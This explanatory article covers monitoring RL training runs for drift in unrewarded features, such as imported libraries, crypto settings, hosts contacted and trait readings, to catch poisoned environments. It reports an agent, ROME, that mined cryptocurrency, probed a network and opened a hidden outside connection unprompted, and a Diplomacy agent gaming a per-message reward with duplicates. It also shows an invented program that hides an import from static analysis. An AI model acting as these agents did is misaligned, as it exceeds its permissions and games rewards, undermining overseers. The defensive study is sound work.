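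For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the intended language. To test this reward, it trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward and held steady with it. With the reward, scores on a maths benchmark stayed about the same and scores on a coding benchmark fell slightly. Because the runs started from the same model and differed in one reward, they are a much better test of what training does than any comparison between products.

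Sullivan and Koller cite the drop in performance as consistent with their theorem that limiting language drift limits reward. A slight drop on one of two benchmarks, in one small model, is weak evidence for the theorem. They also say in a footnote that it is unclear how far language mixing counts as drift from human language, since bilingual people do it too.

The model DeepSeek used for this test already had trouble with some languages. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested it on maths problems in eight languages. Its reasoning stayed in the language of the question for English and Chinese, but often not for Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu, so a team that checked only English prompts would have missed the problem.

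Response length is an older example. People comparing two answers tend to prefer the longer one, so models trained on human preferences learned to write longer answers. Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that much of the measured gain from such training was due to length, as Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) recount in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Developers have since learned to correct for this. DeepSeek, for example, kept the preferred and rejected answers in its helpfulness data similar in length.

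Responses also get longer under verifiable rewards, which don't depend on a human judge. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average response lengthened steadily over 10,400 training steps, while its accuracy on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Longer reasoning gave the model room to check its work and try other approaches, so length probably helped it earn the reward. Length also jumped suddenly at step 8,200 because DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Someone who didn't know about that change might have mistaken the jump for a breakthrough by the model.

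DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as numerous during training. A count like this can rise just because responses get longer, even if the words make up no larger share of the text. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets the spikes as a new stage in the model's reasoning. That may be right, but the length limit doubled at around the same time, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which explains them.

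Length is no longer an unrewarded feature once a developer penalises it, but the penalty can change other features. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most sentences had two correct wordings, one of them shorter, for example because it left out an optional "that". With any length penalty and no KL penalty, the model dropped "that" more than 98% of the time in the phrases it was trained on. It also began dropping "that" in phrases not seen in training. A KL penalty slowed the shift but didn't stop it.

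The runs with neither penalty are the most useful for anyone designing a monitor. Their reward didn't distinguish between the two wordings, yet the preference for the shorter one ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. In the worked example of drift by luck, which used gentle updates and large batches, the share moved by only a few points. Clark and colleagues used only three seeds per setting, but that is enough to show that an unrewarded choice between two equally good options can go all the way to one side by chance. A developer who saw only one of these runs could waste a lot of time looking for a cause other than chance.

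### Between one release and the next

Most published counts compare finished models, usually because the people counting have no access to anything else. The largest recent count, *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026) from the AI-testing company Vals AI, searched for swearing in the reasoning and messages of 102 models across 200,353 attempts at benchmark tasks. Fourteen models swore, all of them released on or after 16 July 2026. The 44 older models never swore in 60,949 attempts. Newer models write much more text, which gives them more opportunities to swear, but 21 of the older models also wrote a lot and never swore in 38,080 attempts.

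Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore the most, in 267 of 3,247 runs (8.2%). On a benchmark of command-line tasks, it swore in 19 of 198 runs, while its April predecessor, V2.5 Pro, swore in none of 198. Half of V2.6 Pro's swearing runs came from one benchmark, in which the model has to rebuild a program without seeing its code. It swore in 67% of runs there and 4.4% of runs on everything else, so the overall rate of 8.2% depends partly on which tasks Vals AI chose.

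Single runs can distort a count even more. In Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), an earlier study of a model from Thinking Machines, the f-word appeared 316 times in 2,655 runs, but 241 of those uses came from just two runs. Counting the runs that contain the word (50 in this case) gives a much steadier measure than counting every use.

A comparison of two models comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Ember-1 is a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that Fireworks trained to match K3 with about 40% fewer reasoning tokens. Its reasoning contained swearing in 1.8% of runs, compared with 0.5% for K3. These rates come from 1,676 runs of Ember-1 and 3,771 of K3, and differences in the mix of tasks may account for part of the gap.

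Nobody has established why the newer models swear. According to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026), Connor Frank, who wrote both of Vals AI's studies, suspects that labs now train on harder tasks, where models run into more dead ends. Runs with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, against 39% for all runs. But those percentages mix easy tasks with hard ones, and hard tasks could cause both the swearing and the failures. If attempts with swearing do no worse than other attempts at the same task, GRPO would not discourage swearing, even though swearing goes with failure overall.

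Almost all the swearing is in the reasoning, which may also matter because some rewards for good manners don't cover that part of the output. When DeepSeek trained R1, for example, its helpfulness reward covered only the final summary.

Zamaraeva and colleagues measured how often models use the ordinary phrase "rather than". They gave models the titles and abstracts of 200 language-technology papers from 2019 and had them write the rest. The phrase appeared 0.11 times per 1,000 words in the original papers, 0.08 times in text from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 1.62 times in text from GPT-5.6-sol. GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times per 1,000 words, 18 times the rate in the original papers. Three recent Claude models, tested on fewer papers, used it more often than the original papers did but less often than the two newer GPT models.

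To find out which stage of training is responsible, they repeated the test on three saved versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model: after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after RLVR. The rate was no higher at the end than at the beginning. They still suspect preference training, because raters in open preference datasets favoured the phrase and open reward models gave higher scores to sentences that contained it. To explain why preference training left Tülu unaffected, they attribute the habit to the preference data and objectives of commercial developers, which outsiders can't inspect.

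A similar split appears in Chinese. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured how often the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y" occurs per 10,000 characters, and found it 0.942 times in human writing and 2.38 to 8.68 times in text from commercial models. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times.

Other habits seem to grow from one training stage to the next. Clark and colleagues also counted features that make English harder to read, such as long strings of nouns, rare word pairs, and verbs like "eat" or "bite" with inanimate subjects. They compared each model's sentences with paraphrases made by machine-translating them into Japanese and back. In the Olmo 3 family, several of these features were more common in the original sentences than in the paraphrases, and the gap widened from the base model to the instruction-following model to the reasoning model. Translation tends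 to smooth out any distinctive style, which inflates the gap, but that alone would not explain why it widens.

Habits can also fade. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), GPT-4o-mini used the Korean verb for "contribute" in 77% of the abstracts it wrote. Two models from 2026 used that verb and two other words common in GPT-4o-mini's abstracts in only 1% to 6% of theirs, but they overused new words, such as the verb for "suggest". Checking only for suspicious words listed in 2024 would have shown a large improvement and missed the new habits.

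Counts like these also depend on the human writing used for comparison. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of stock phrases, includes the em dash, which the median model used at least three times as often as people did in essays and chat. But the human texts are old enough that people's punctuation may have changed since, and *SlopBench* recommends reporting the em dash separately.

Comparing releases from the same family removes some of these problems. *The One-Word Census* (2026) scores 105 models on how unusual their one-word answers are compared with those of other models. When each model gave its most likely answer, DeepSeek's v3-0324 scored 1.48, which was among the more conventional results, and v3.2 scored 2.03. According to DeepSeek's documentation, v3.2 descends from the same base with no separate pretraining run, so the difference must have arisen after that base. v3.2 had both further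 general training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, and either could have caused the difference. Separating their effects would require a checkpoint saved between the two.

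## Which features are worth recording?

A script can count almost any property of an output, so a team needs a way to choose which ones to record. Four criteria help: how much harm a shift could cause, how much freedom the verifier leaves the model, how much work extraction takes and how reliable it is, and how stable the feature is in clean runs, meaning training runs that nobody has tampered with. Mentions of goblins and swear words, for example, are easy to count, but a rise in either does little damage. A change in the packages that a coding model installs is harder to notice and could do much more harm.

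The harm a feature can do depends on how people use the output. If they run the code, every import lets the library's owner run code on their machines, which a stylistic feature such as frequent semicolons does not.

Freedom means that answers can differ in the feature and still pass. If the tests expect a pandas table, nearly every passing program will import pandas, and a rising count of pandas imports mostly reflects the model getting better at the task. A team can measure freedom by checking how often the passing rollouts for each task differ in the feature. This measure depends on the model as well as the tests, since a model that always chooses library A will show no variation even where the tests would accept library B.

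If a counting script makes the same mistakes at every checkpoint, they mostly cancel in a comparison between checkpoints. Mistakes that become more or less common as the outputs change are a bigger problem, because they look like drift.

Some features are much more stable across clean runs than others. Clark and colleagues' runs without penalties settled on different wordings by chance, so the final level of a feature like that cannot distinguish a poisoned run from a clean one. But if no clean run has ever contacted a particular server, a single contact justifies a look. Freedom and stability often conflict, because the features a verifier leaves open can vary by chance as well as through an attacker's influence.

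The table applies the criteria to the main candidates. Few developers publish counts from clean runs, so the last column is mostly an educated guess.

| Feature | Harm if it shifts | Freedom | Extraction | Stability in clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported libraries | High | High where libraries overlap | Cheap, fairly reliable | Medium |
| Package versions | High | High | Cheap if a dependency file exists | Medium |
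| Network calls in code | High | Depends on the task | Addresses may exist only at run time | High in offline tasks |
| Shell commands, file access | High | Medium | Easy to find, harder to interpret | Medium |
| Cryptographic settings | High | High | One rule per library | Probably high |
| Coding idioms | Low | High | Cheap | Low |
| Recommended sources, products | Medium to high | High | Links easy, names harder | Medium |
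| Length | Low | High | Trivial | Low |
| Vocabulary | Usually low | High | Trivial | Varies by word |
| Tools called | Medium | Medium | Already in the agent's log | Low early in training |
| Hosts contacted | High | Depends on the task | Already in the network log | High |

### Code

Imports do well on the first three criteria, but they are easy to misinterpret when extracted. An import names a module, which may have a different name from the package that supplies it. For example, programmers install `beautifulsoup4` but import `bs4`. Some imports do not refer to a public package. When Twist and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B to start a database project, 96% of its responses imported `models`, almost certainly a file the project was supposed to contain. A monitor should therefore check each name against the project's own files and Python's standard library before counting it as outside code.

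Dependency files list the packages a project needs, often with version numbers. If an attacker who controls library B adds malicious code later, a project that accepts any newer version of B may install that code at the next build. A project that fixes B at today's version won't install it until someone updates the version. Tests run today pass in both cases, so the number of packages a model leaves without a fixed version is worth recording.

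Programs can also access the network, other programs and files while they run. A script that totals sales figures from a local file doesn't need to contact a server, so a network call in that environment stands out. Python's `subprocess` module can run other programs, including the package installer, so a model can add library B without editing the dependency file. These calls are easy to find, but a program can use the same function to open `sales.csv` or the user's private keys, so the monitor has to record which file the program opens, or at least what kind of file.

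Cryptographic settings are a good candidate because ordinary tests rarely constrain them. A test that encrypts a message, decrypts it and compares the result with the original will pass even if the cipher is insecure. Ordinary tests also tend to miss passwords hashed with MD5, an obsolete function that is far too fast for the purpose, and login tokens generated with Python's `random` module, whose output an attacker can predict. Someone who makes such choices more common could benefit without owning a library. Each library has its own names for these settings, so a team has to write separate rules, but a few dozen would probably cover the common mistakes.

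Coding idioms, such as writing a loop where a one-line expression would do, almost never affect the reward, and they drift for many reasons. Recording a few is enough, mainly to show how much coding style is changing overall.

### Reading a program without running it

Python's built-in `ast` module makes much of this extraction straightforward. It reads a program without running it and builds a syntax tree, in which each statement, function call and value is a separate node. Here is an invented answer to the sales task, with `library_b` standing for the attacker's library:

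```python
"""Total the sales for each region.

For very large files, try this instead:
import polars as pl
"""
import importlib
import pandas as pd
from requests import get

def totals(url):
    rows = get(url, verify=False).json()
    b = importlib.import_module("library" + "_b")
    return b.total(pd.DataFrame(rows), by="region")
```

The top level of its tree has five nodes:

```
Module
  Expr          the description in quotation marks
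  Import        importlib
  Import        pandas as pd
  ImportFrom    requests: get
  FunctionDef   totals
```

A short function can walk through the tree and collect the imports:

```python
import ast

def imported_names(source):
    names = set()
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            names.update(a.name.split(".")[0] for a in node.names)
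        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.level == 0:
            names.add(node.module.split(".")[0])
    return names
```

It returns `importlib`, `pandas` and `requests`. It correctly leaves out Polars, which appears only in the description, whereas a search for lines beginning with "import" would count it. (The condition on `node.level` skips relative imports, which refer to the project's own files.)

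The tree also contains the call to `get` with `verify=False`, which turns off the check on the server's identity. A test that mocks the server would pass with or without that setting, so the setting deserves its own rule.

But the function misses `library_b`, because the program builds the name from two strings at runtime. A more thorough script could join the strings, but it could not determine a name that the program downloads or reads from a file. Parsing also misses code that a program stores as text and runs with `exec`, and any further packages that an imported package loads. A sensible workaround is to count uses of `importlib`, `__import__` and `exec` as separate features. Answers to simple tasks seldom need them, so a rise would be easy to notice.

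Programs with syntax errors can distort import counts, because `ast.parse` rejects them. Suppose half of all programs use pandas throughout training, but 20% of outputs fail to parse at the start and only 2% at the end. A script that treats a failure as "no imports" would show pandas rising from 40% to 49%, only because the model had learned to write valid Python. The team should exclude outputs that fail to parse from the count and track the failure rate separately.

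The verifier runs most programs anyway, so the sandbox (the isolated system they run in) can log the modules each one loads. That would catch `library_b`, but it would also count NumPy for every program that uses pandas, because pandas loads NumPy itself, and it would miss any import in a branch that the tests never reach. The two counts measure slightly different things, so it makes sense to keep both and to read any program that loads a package that can't be traced to its source code.

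### Text and agents

Recommendations can do harm even when the output contains no code, for example if a model begins sending people with medical questions to one company's website. Links are easy to extract, but product names are harder because one product may have several names and some names are ordinary words.

Asking a checkpoint which library it recommends doesn't reliably show which one it will use in code, so recommendations and code need separate counts. Twist and colleagues asked eight models to rank programming languages for five projects, then compared the answers with the code the models wrote for the same projects. The top recommendation matched the most-used language in only 7 of 40 cases.

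Length and vocabulary are very easy to record, and both change even in healthy runs. Length is worth logging because longer outputs have more room for links, imports and other features. For vocabulary, counting every word is safer than counting a short list of words, because somebody must already have noticed the problem to know which words to list, as with OpenAI's search for creature words.

An agent's log already lists the tools it called. Tool use changes a lot in healthy runs, because much of the training is meant to teach it, but odd habits can appear among the useful ones. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a large Qwen model with GRPO to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent in certain phases, and the agent learned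 to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate entries in its diary, which earned nothing. The most likely explanation is that a rewarded habit spread to a similar action.

Records of the hosts an agent contacts are especially useful because they don't depend on what the agent writes. For example, a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from training servers during reinforcement learning of ROME, a coding agent built by a team affiliated with Alibaba, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to probe the internal network. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the agent had also opened a hidden connection from inside the system to an outside computer. Nobody had instructed it to do any of this.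 The researchers at first took the alerts for an ordinary security incident. If each network record included the number of the rollout that produced it, a team could trace such alerts to the agent much faster.

### Starting levels

Published studies of finished models give some idea of where these counts begin. From the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark, Twist and colleagues kept 525 whose descriptions did not name the libraries in the reference solution. They told each model to use an outside library and had it answer every task three times. Milder wordings of the instruction gave similar results. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, and NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib were the three most used by every model. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it.

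These percentages need some care. The study counted a task if any of the answers imported the library, so pandas' 58% is not the share of programs that used it. If every answer had an independent one-in-four chance of importing pandas, about 58% of tasks would have at least one such answer out of three:

$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 0.58$$

Answers to the same task tend to agree, so the real share is probably well above a quarter. A monitor should count outputs to avoid the ambiguity.

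Starting levels also vary a lot between models. Twist and colleagues asked each model 100 times for the initial code of a deep learning project. GPT-4o-mini used TensorFlow in 97% of its responses, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch. For a web server, Llama-3.2-3B always chose Flask, but Sonnet chose FastAPI 48% of the time and Flask 39%. By the $p(1-p)$ rule from the Price equation, reward could shift Sonnet's choice of web framework fairly quickly, but Llama's hardly at all.

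Part of that difference may come from temperature settings. The open models ran at default temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7 and the closed ones at 1.0, and a higher temperature makes a model's choices more varied. A team that measures its starting level at one temperature and its checkpoints at another would mistake the effect of temperature for drift.

To measure provider preferences, Catal and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, such as storing files or sending messages between programs, in which several providers offer a comparable service. They split each scenario into four tasks, wrote each task in three prompt styles, and collected five answers to each prompt from 13 models, for a total of 15,600 programs. In a second test, ten of the models acted as agents and built complete ten-file projects. The table shows how far three models' preference for their own provider exceeded that of the unaffiliated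 controls (DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast).

| Model | Excess preference, single program | Excess preference, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Amazon Nova Pro | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure was negative for single programs but +16.3 points as an agent. Nova Pro's excess as an agent also differed greatly with the prompt, from 51.0 points when the prompt just described the task to 10.6 when it listed the alternatives. A starting level measured with one kind of prompt is therefore a poor guide to the level with another, so the prompt panel should resemble the work the model does in each environment.

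The choices within a project also depend on one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a Google service for the first file in 75.6% of its projects. When it did, Google's share of the provider choices in four later files averaged 90.3%, even though those files had no technical need to match. Counting all ten files as separate observations would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, so a monitor should count projects.

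Catal and colleagues assigned programs to providers by searching for telltale names of packages and services. Two of them labeled 400 programs by hand, settled their 27 disagreements and used the results to improve the search, which then matched the human labels on 397. That agreement is impressive but a little inflated, because they measured it on the same 400 programs they had used to improve the search. Twist and colleagues checked their own extraction on 100 random samples, which is enough to catch gross errors but not to measure how often rare ones occur.

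### A fixed list or a full log

A fixed list contains features that someone chose in advance, perhaps the 50 most common libraries, the settings that weaken encryption and the domains of the big cloud providers. Each item has a known starting level, and testing fewer items produces fewer false alarms. But if library B is obscure, it won't be on the list, and an attacker who has seen the list can choose a feature that isn't on it.

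A team can instead log every import and every domain. This takes little storage, and so does saving the outputs themselves. For a panel of 2,000 prompts with answers of 10,000 tokens, the outputs take up roughly 80 megabytes per checkpoint. If the team thinks of a new feature halfway through training, it can use the saved outputs to measure that feature from the beginning.

The difficulty with a full log is that most names in it are rare, and new ones have no starting level. One solution is to treat "a name never seen before" as a feature with a rate of its own. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance of the next item being new is approximately

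$$\frac{\text{number of names seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of items seen}}$$

Suppose a clean log holds 20,000 imports and 60 names appear in it exactly once. The chance that the next import is new is about 60/20,000, or 0.3%, so the next 2,000 imports should include around six new names, and 40 would be surprising. This estimate assumes that imports are independent. Imports from rollouts of the same task aren't independent, so it's better to count each name once per task.

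The number of tasks each new name appears in matters, as well as the number of new names. A name that appears in ten unrelated tasks needs an explanation, whereas names that each appear once are probably typing errors, invented packages or unusual but real choices. A script can check whether a name exists in the public package registry, when someone registered it and how many people download it. Unregistered names are a risk too, because an attacker can register one that a model keeps inventing.

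It also helps to group names by owner, as Catal and colleagues did for cloud providers. A company that gains from a poisoned environment may own several packages and domains, each appearing too rarely to stand out on its own.

In practice, a short list of features for quick alarms works well alongside a full log for a slower search. Anything the search finds can then go on the list.

### Finding differences without naming them first

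Even a full log covers only the features someone chose to record. It would not show that a model had become more flattering or had stopped admitting uncertainty if nobody had chosen to track those changes. Some methods instead compare two sets of outputs and look for any differences.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared two such methods in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). Both methods use two models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. In the first, a language model describes the differences between each pair of responses, a program groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarizes each group in one sentence, such as "model A uses more tables". The second passes the responses through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder and picks out the autoencoder features whose frequency differs most between the two models.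 In both methods, another language model checks the proposed differences on 500 new prompts.

The two methods did about equally well overall. Applied to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both detected that the newer one used more tables, a change Google had not documented. A simple count confirmed the increase, from 0.7% of responses to 13.9%.

The tests on models with a known change were more revealing. One used a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice, although it appeared in only 3.4% of the new pairs. Only the language-model method detected that average response length had fallen from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. Any script that counts words would have caught this drop, which is a good reason to monitor simple features such as length alongside more complex ones.

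The other was a Gemma model trained to assume its user was a woman. Both methods missed this assumption and reported only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The researchers later found that few prompts gave the assumption a chance to appear and that no response stated it. A monitor for library choice would fail in the same way if few of its prompts called for a library.

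*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the autoencoder method found larger differences than the language-model methods and cost between a half and an eighth as much. Kempf and colleagues, who saw no clear winner, used an improved language-model method, which may explain the different result. For a long training run, the cost matters more than the small differences in quality. The reader model processes each checkpoint's outputs once and the results can be reused in every later comparison, while the language-model method has to read both sets of outputs again for each new pair of checkpoints.

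Jiang and colleagues also searched the training data of Tülu 3 for features that tended to occur together. They found that maths prompts in a particular format made the model add "I hope it is correct" to its answers. This has the structure of a backdoor, with a trigger in the prompt and a fixed response, though nobody appears to have planted it. They didn't have to guess the trigger or the response in advance to find it.

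Yan and colleagues applied both kinds of method to actual reinforcement learning. They took 900 games from 25 training steps of a successful Diplomacy run and looked for autoencoder features that rose or fell as training went on. They found the duplicate diary entries this way, as well as a growing habit of talking like Napoleon and using royal titles. Descriptions of related features were more informative when the features were grouped. Of the 29 group descriptions, 26 significantly improved language models' ability to tell early text from late text, compared with 9 of 20 descriptions of single features and 3 of 14 summaries written by a language model.

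People found the descriptions harder to use. In a test with 32 volunteers, one description raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but another, about switching into foreign languages, lowered it by 28, partly because several of the short samples contained no foreign words. A description of a difference is best treated as a lead to check. Yan and colleagues confirmed the duplicates with an ordinary text search, and the monitor should use the same kind of search.

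### Readings from inside the model

A team with access to the model's weights can also record its internal activity, such as how active it is along trait directions. To find the direction for honesty, for example, researchers instruct the model to be honest in some prompts and dishonest in others, then take the difference between its average internal activity in the two cases.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. They wanted to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. At each checkpoint they fed the model 115 neutral prompts and averaged its internal activity at the end of the prompt,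 before it had written anything. The reading for trait $t$ at checkpoint $k$ is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\big) \cdot d_t$$

where $\bar{h}^{(k)}$ is the average activity at that checkpoint, $\bar{h}^{(0)}$ is the average before training, and $d_t$ is the trait's direction. A statistical model then used the seven readings to predict how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

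Nghiem and colleagues fitted this monitor for four models on four training datasets and tested it on three others. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a random dangerous checkpoint gets a higher score than a random safe one, was 0.989. When they replaced the seven traits with seven aspects of style, including formality, humour and wordiness, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, not much better than the 43.9% it missed with seven random directions. This weakens the case for using changes in style to detect changes in values.

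The result comes from supervised fine-tuning, and Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether it would hold for reinforcement learning or for deliberately hidden backdoors. The monitor also gave little advance warning. Of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before misbehaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four.

A more serious limitation for detecting poisoning is that the monitor has to learn from examples of dangerous training. When trained without the datasets of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When the researchers also removed the only remaining dataset that made all four models dangerous, it missed 68%. A developer won't usually have examples of what an attacker plans to do. A preference for library B also seems unlikely to register as a change in honesty or harmlessness, so counting imports remains the better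 way to detect it.

Internal readings are most useful when a change doesn't show in the outputs. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Kaplan took internal trait readings using code from Nghiem and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, the readings and the answers shifted together. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, the readings shifted steadily but the answers barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, Qwen's answers shifted steadily too. If users can turn off a model's reasoning, a team should record the model's features in both modes.

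Kaplan also found that an overall score for seven kinds of behaviour stayed flat while two of them clearly shifted. The same could easily happen to an index that combined many unrewarded features into one number.

### When the measuring tool moves

Sparse autoencoders provide thousands of internal features in place of seven traits. They did poorly in the comparison by Nghiem and colleagues, missing at least 31.8% of dangerous checkpoints. However, that autoencoder had only 256 features, whereas the one Soubki and colleagues used had 32,768. A team following such features through training has to decide whether to retrain the autoencoder as the model changes, and retraining can itself create the drift the team is trying to measure.

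The anonymous project *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* measured how much features move when only the autoencoder is retrained. It retrained an autoencoder on the activity of an unchanged model, using the same recipe as for real checkpoints, so any movement in the features had to come from the retraining. It compared this movement with the drift across checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning with PPO. For one layer and one type of autoencoder, it reports a share of 95.1%, or 91.3% after adjusting for features that never moved. This appears to be the fraction of the measured drift that retraining alone reproduces. A chart of feature drift is hard to trust without this control, although the share could be quite different for another model because all the real series come from a single sequence of checkpoints.

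The cause is that training an autoencoder has many almost equally good solutions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* offers further evidence. It reports that, with limited computing power, autoencoders trained from different random seeds can appear to have finished learning even though their features match one another hardly better than random features would.

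The obvious remedy is to train the autoencoder once and freeze it. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) took autoencoders trained on six base models and tested them on the chat versions. The autoencoders reconstructed the chat models' internal activity only about 7–9% less well. Much of the change was in which existing features were active, and a frozen autoencoder can record that. But the model may gradually come to represent a concept along a different direction, and then the frozen feature no longer measures quite the same thing. Soubki and colleagues recommend checking for this periodically.

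A separate reader model, like the one Jiang and colleagues used, avoids both problems. Neither the reader nor its autoencoder changes during training, so a given text always gets the same score. The transmission term in the Price equation is therefore zero, as it is for a count of imports. But a reader model processes only the text, so even a carefully built autoencoder could not have found the Gemma model's assumption about women in responses that never expressed it.

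## How is drift measured across checkpoints and environments?

Suppose a team has reliable scripts to count its chosen features. It is training a coding model in 50 environments, one of which contains table-handling tasks like the one with the sales records. When training starts, library B appears in 2% of the programs the model writes in that environment. A few thousand steps later, it appears in 4%. Whether this increase reflects drift depends on which programs the team counted and how much the figure could have changed by chance.

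### Training rollouts or a fixed panel

Training rollouts cost nothing extra, but a change in their mix of tasks can look like drift. Suppose a library appears in 40% of programs in one environment and 5% in another. If half the tasks come from each, the overall figure is 22.5%. If the mix moves to 80/20, it becomes

$$0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 33\%$$

although the model has not changed at all. The same thing could have happened with the goblins. If twice as many people had switched on the Nerdy personality, OpenAI's figures imply that the overall rate would have risen by about 66% with no change to the model.

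In reinforcement learning, the mix of training prompts changes by design. *DAPO* (2025), like *Olmo 3*, drops prompts whose attempts all get the same score, and the number of prompts the model always answers correctly keeps growing during training. *MedVision* (2025), on medical image analysis, removes solved examples from training and later mixes some back in, up to 30% of the total. In *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains an agent in four environments at once, 82.66% of the eligible tasks of one kind had no successful rollout at first, so the system uses a sampling scheme that wastes fewer attempts on them.

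A partial remedy is to calculate the rate in each environment separately and average the rates with fixed weights. With equal weights, the library above stays at 22.5%. This doesn't help if the mix of tasks changes within an environment, for example because the easy table tasks drop out first. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes a schedule that avoids some of this by including eight tasks from each of three levels in every batch, so the balance between levels stays fixed.

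Training rollouts have two smaller problems. First, some rollouts come from an older copy of the model, so the log should record which version wrote each output. *Maco-RL*, for example, updates the copy that writes rollouts only after training on all four environments. Second, an agent that sees library A time out may switch to B within the same attempt, so the count reflects both the model's habits and its reaction to the timeout.

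A fixed prompt panel removes the problem of a changing prompt mix. Soubki and colleagues ran theirs every five updates in the hint experiment. The drawback is the number of rollouts it needs. Collecting 4,000 in each of 50 environments takes 200,000 per checkpoint, about as many as 1,000 training steps produce at *CrossEnv*'s batch size of 192. Few teams would run that many, so a sensible compromise is a large panel for the few environments that matter most and perhaps 200 rollouts for each of the others. The training rollouts can then serve as a rough screen in every environment, and the panel can be used to confirm anything odd.

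The panel must also run on the same software and settings each time. Kaplan found that readings from one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly samples answers to fixed prompts to detect changes in the model behind a commercial interface. In tests, it detected a change in serving software or numerical precision at the next check, so a team that upgrades its servers halfway through a run could easily mistake the effect for drift.

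### Putting a number on the change

For a single library, the difference in proportions is usually enough, and it is easy to understand. B rose by 2 percentage points, from 2% to 4%.

A choice among several options needs a measure that covers all of them. Say that every program in the table environment uses exactly one table library, and that the starting shares are 70% for A, 20% for C, 8% for D and 2% for B. Write $q_j$ for the starting share of library $j$ and $p_j$ for its later share. The total variation distance is

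$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

which is the smallest share of programs that would have to switch library to turn one distribution into the other.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for distributions that share nothing.

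The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking. Lenders use it to check whether current customers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. It is

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

and by a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

The table shows how these measures respond when library A loses ground to a rare library and to a common one.

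| What A loses | TV | JS | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points to B (2% → 10%) | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.14 |
| 8 points to C (20% → 28%) | 0.08 | 0.0046 | 0.037 |
| 2 points to B (2% → 4%) | 0.02 | 0.0018 | 0.014 |

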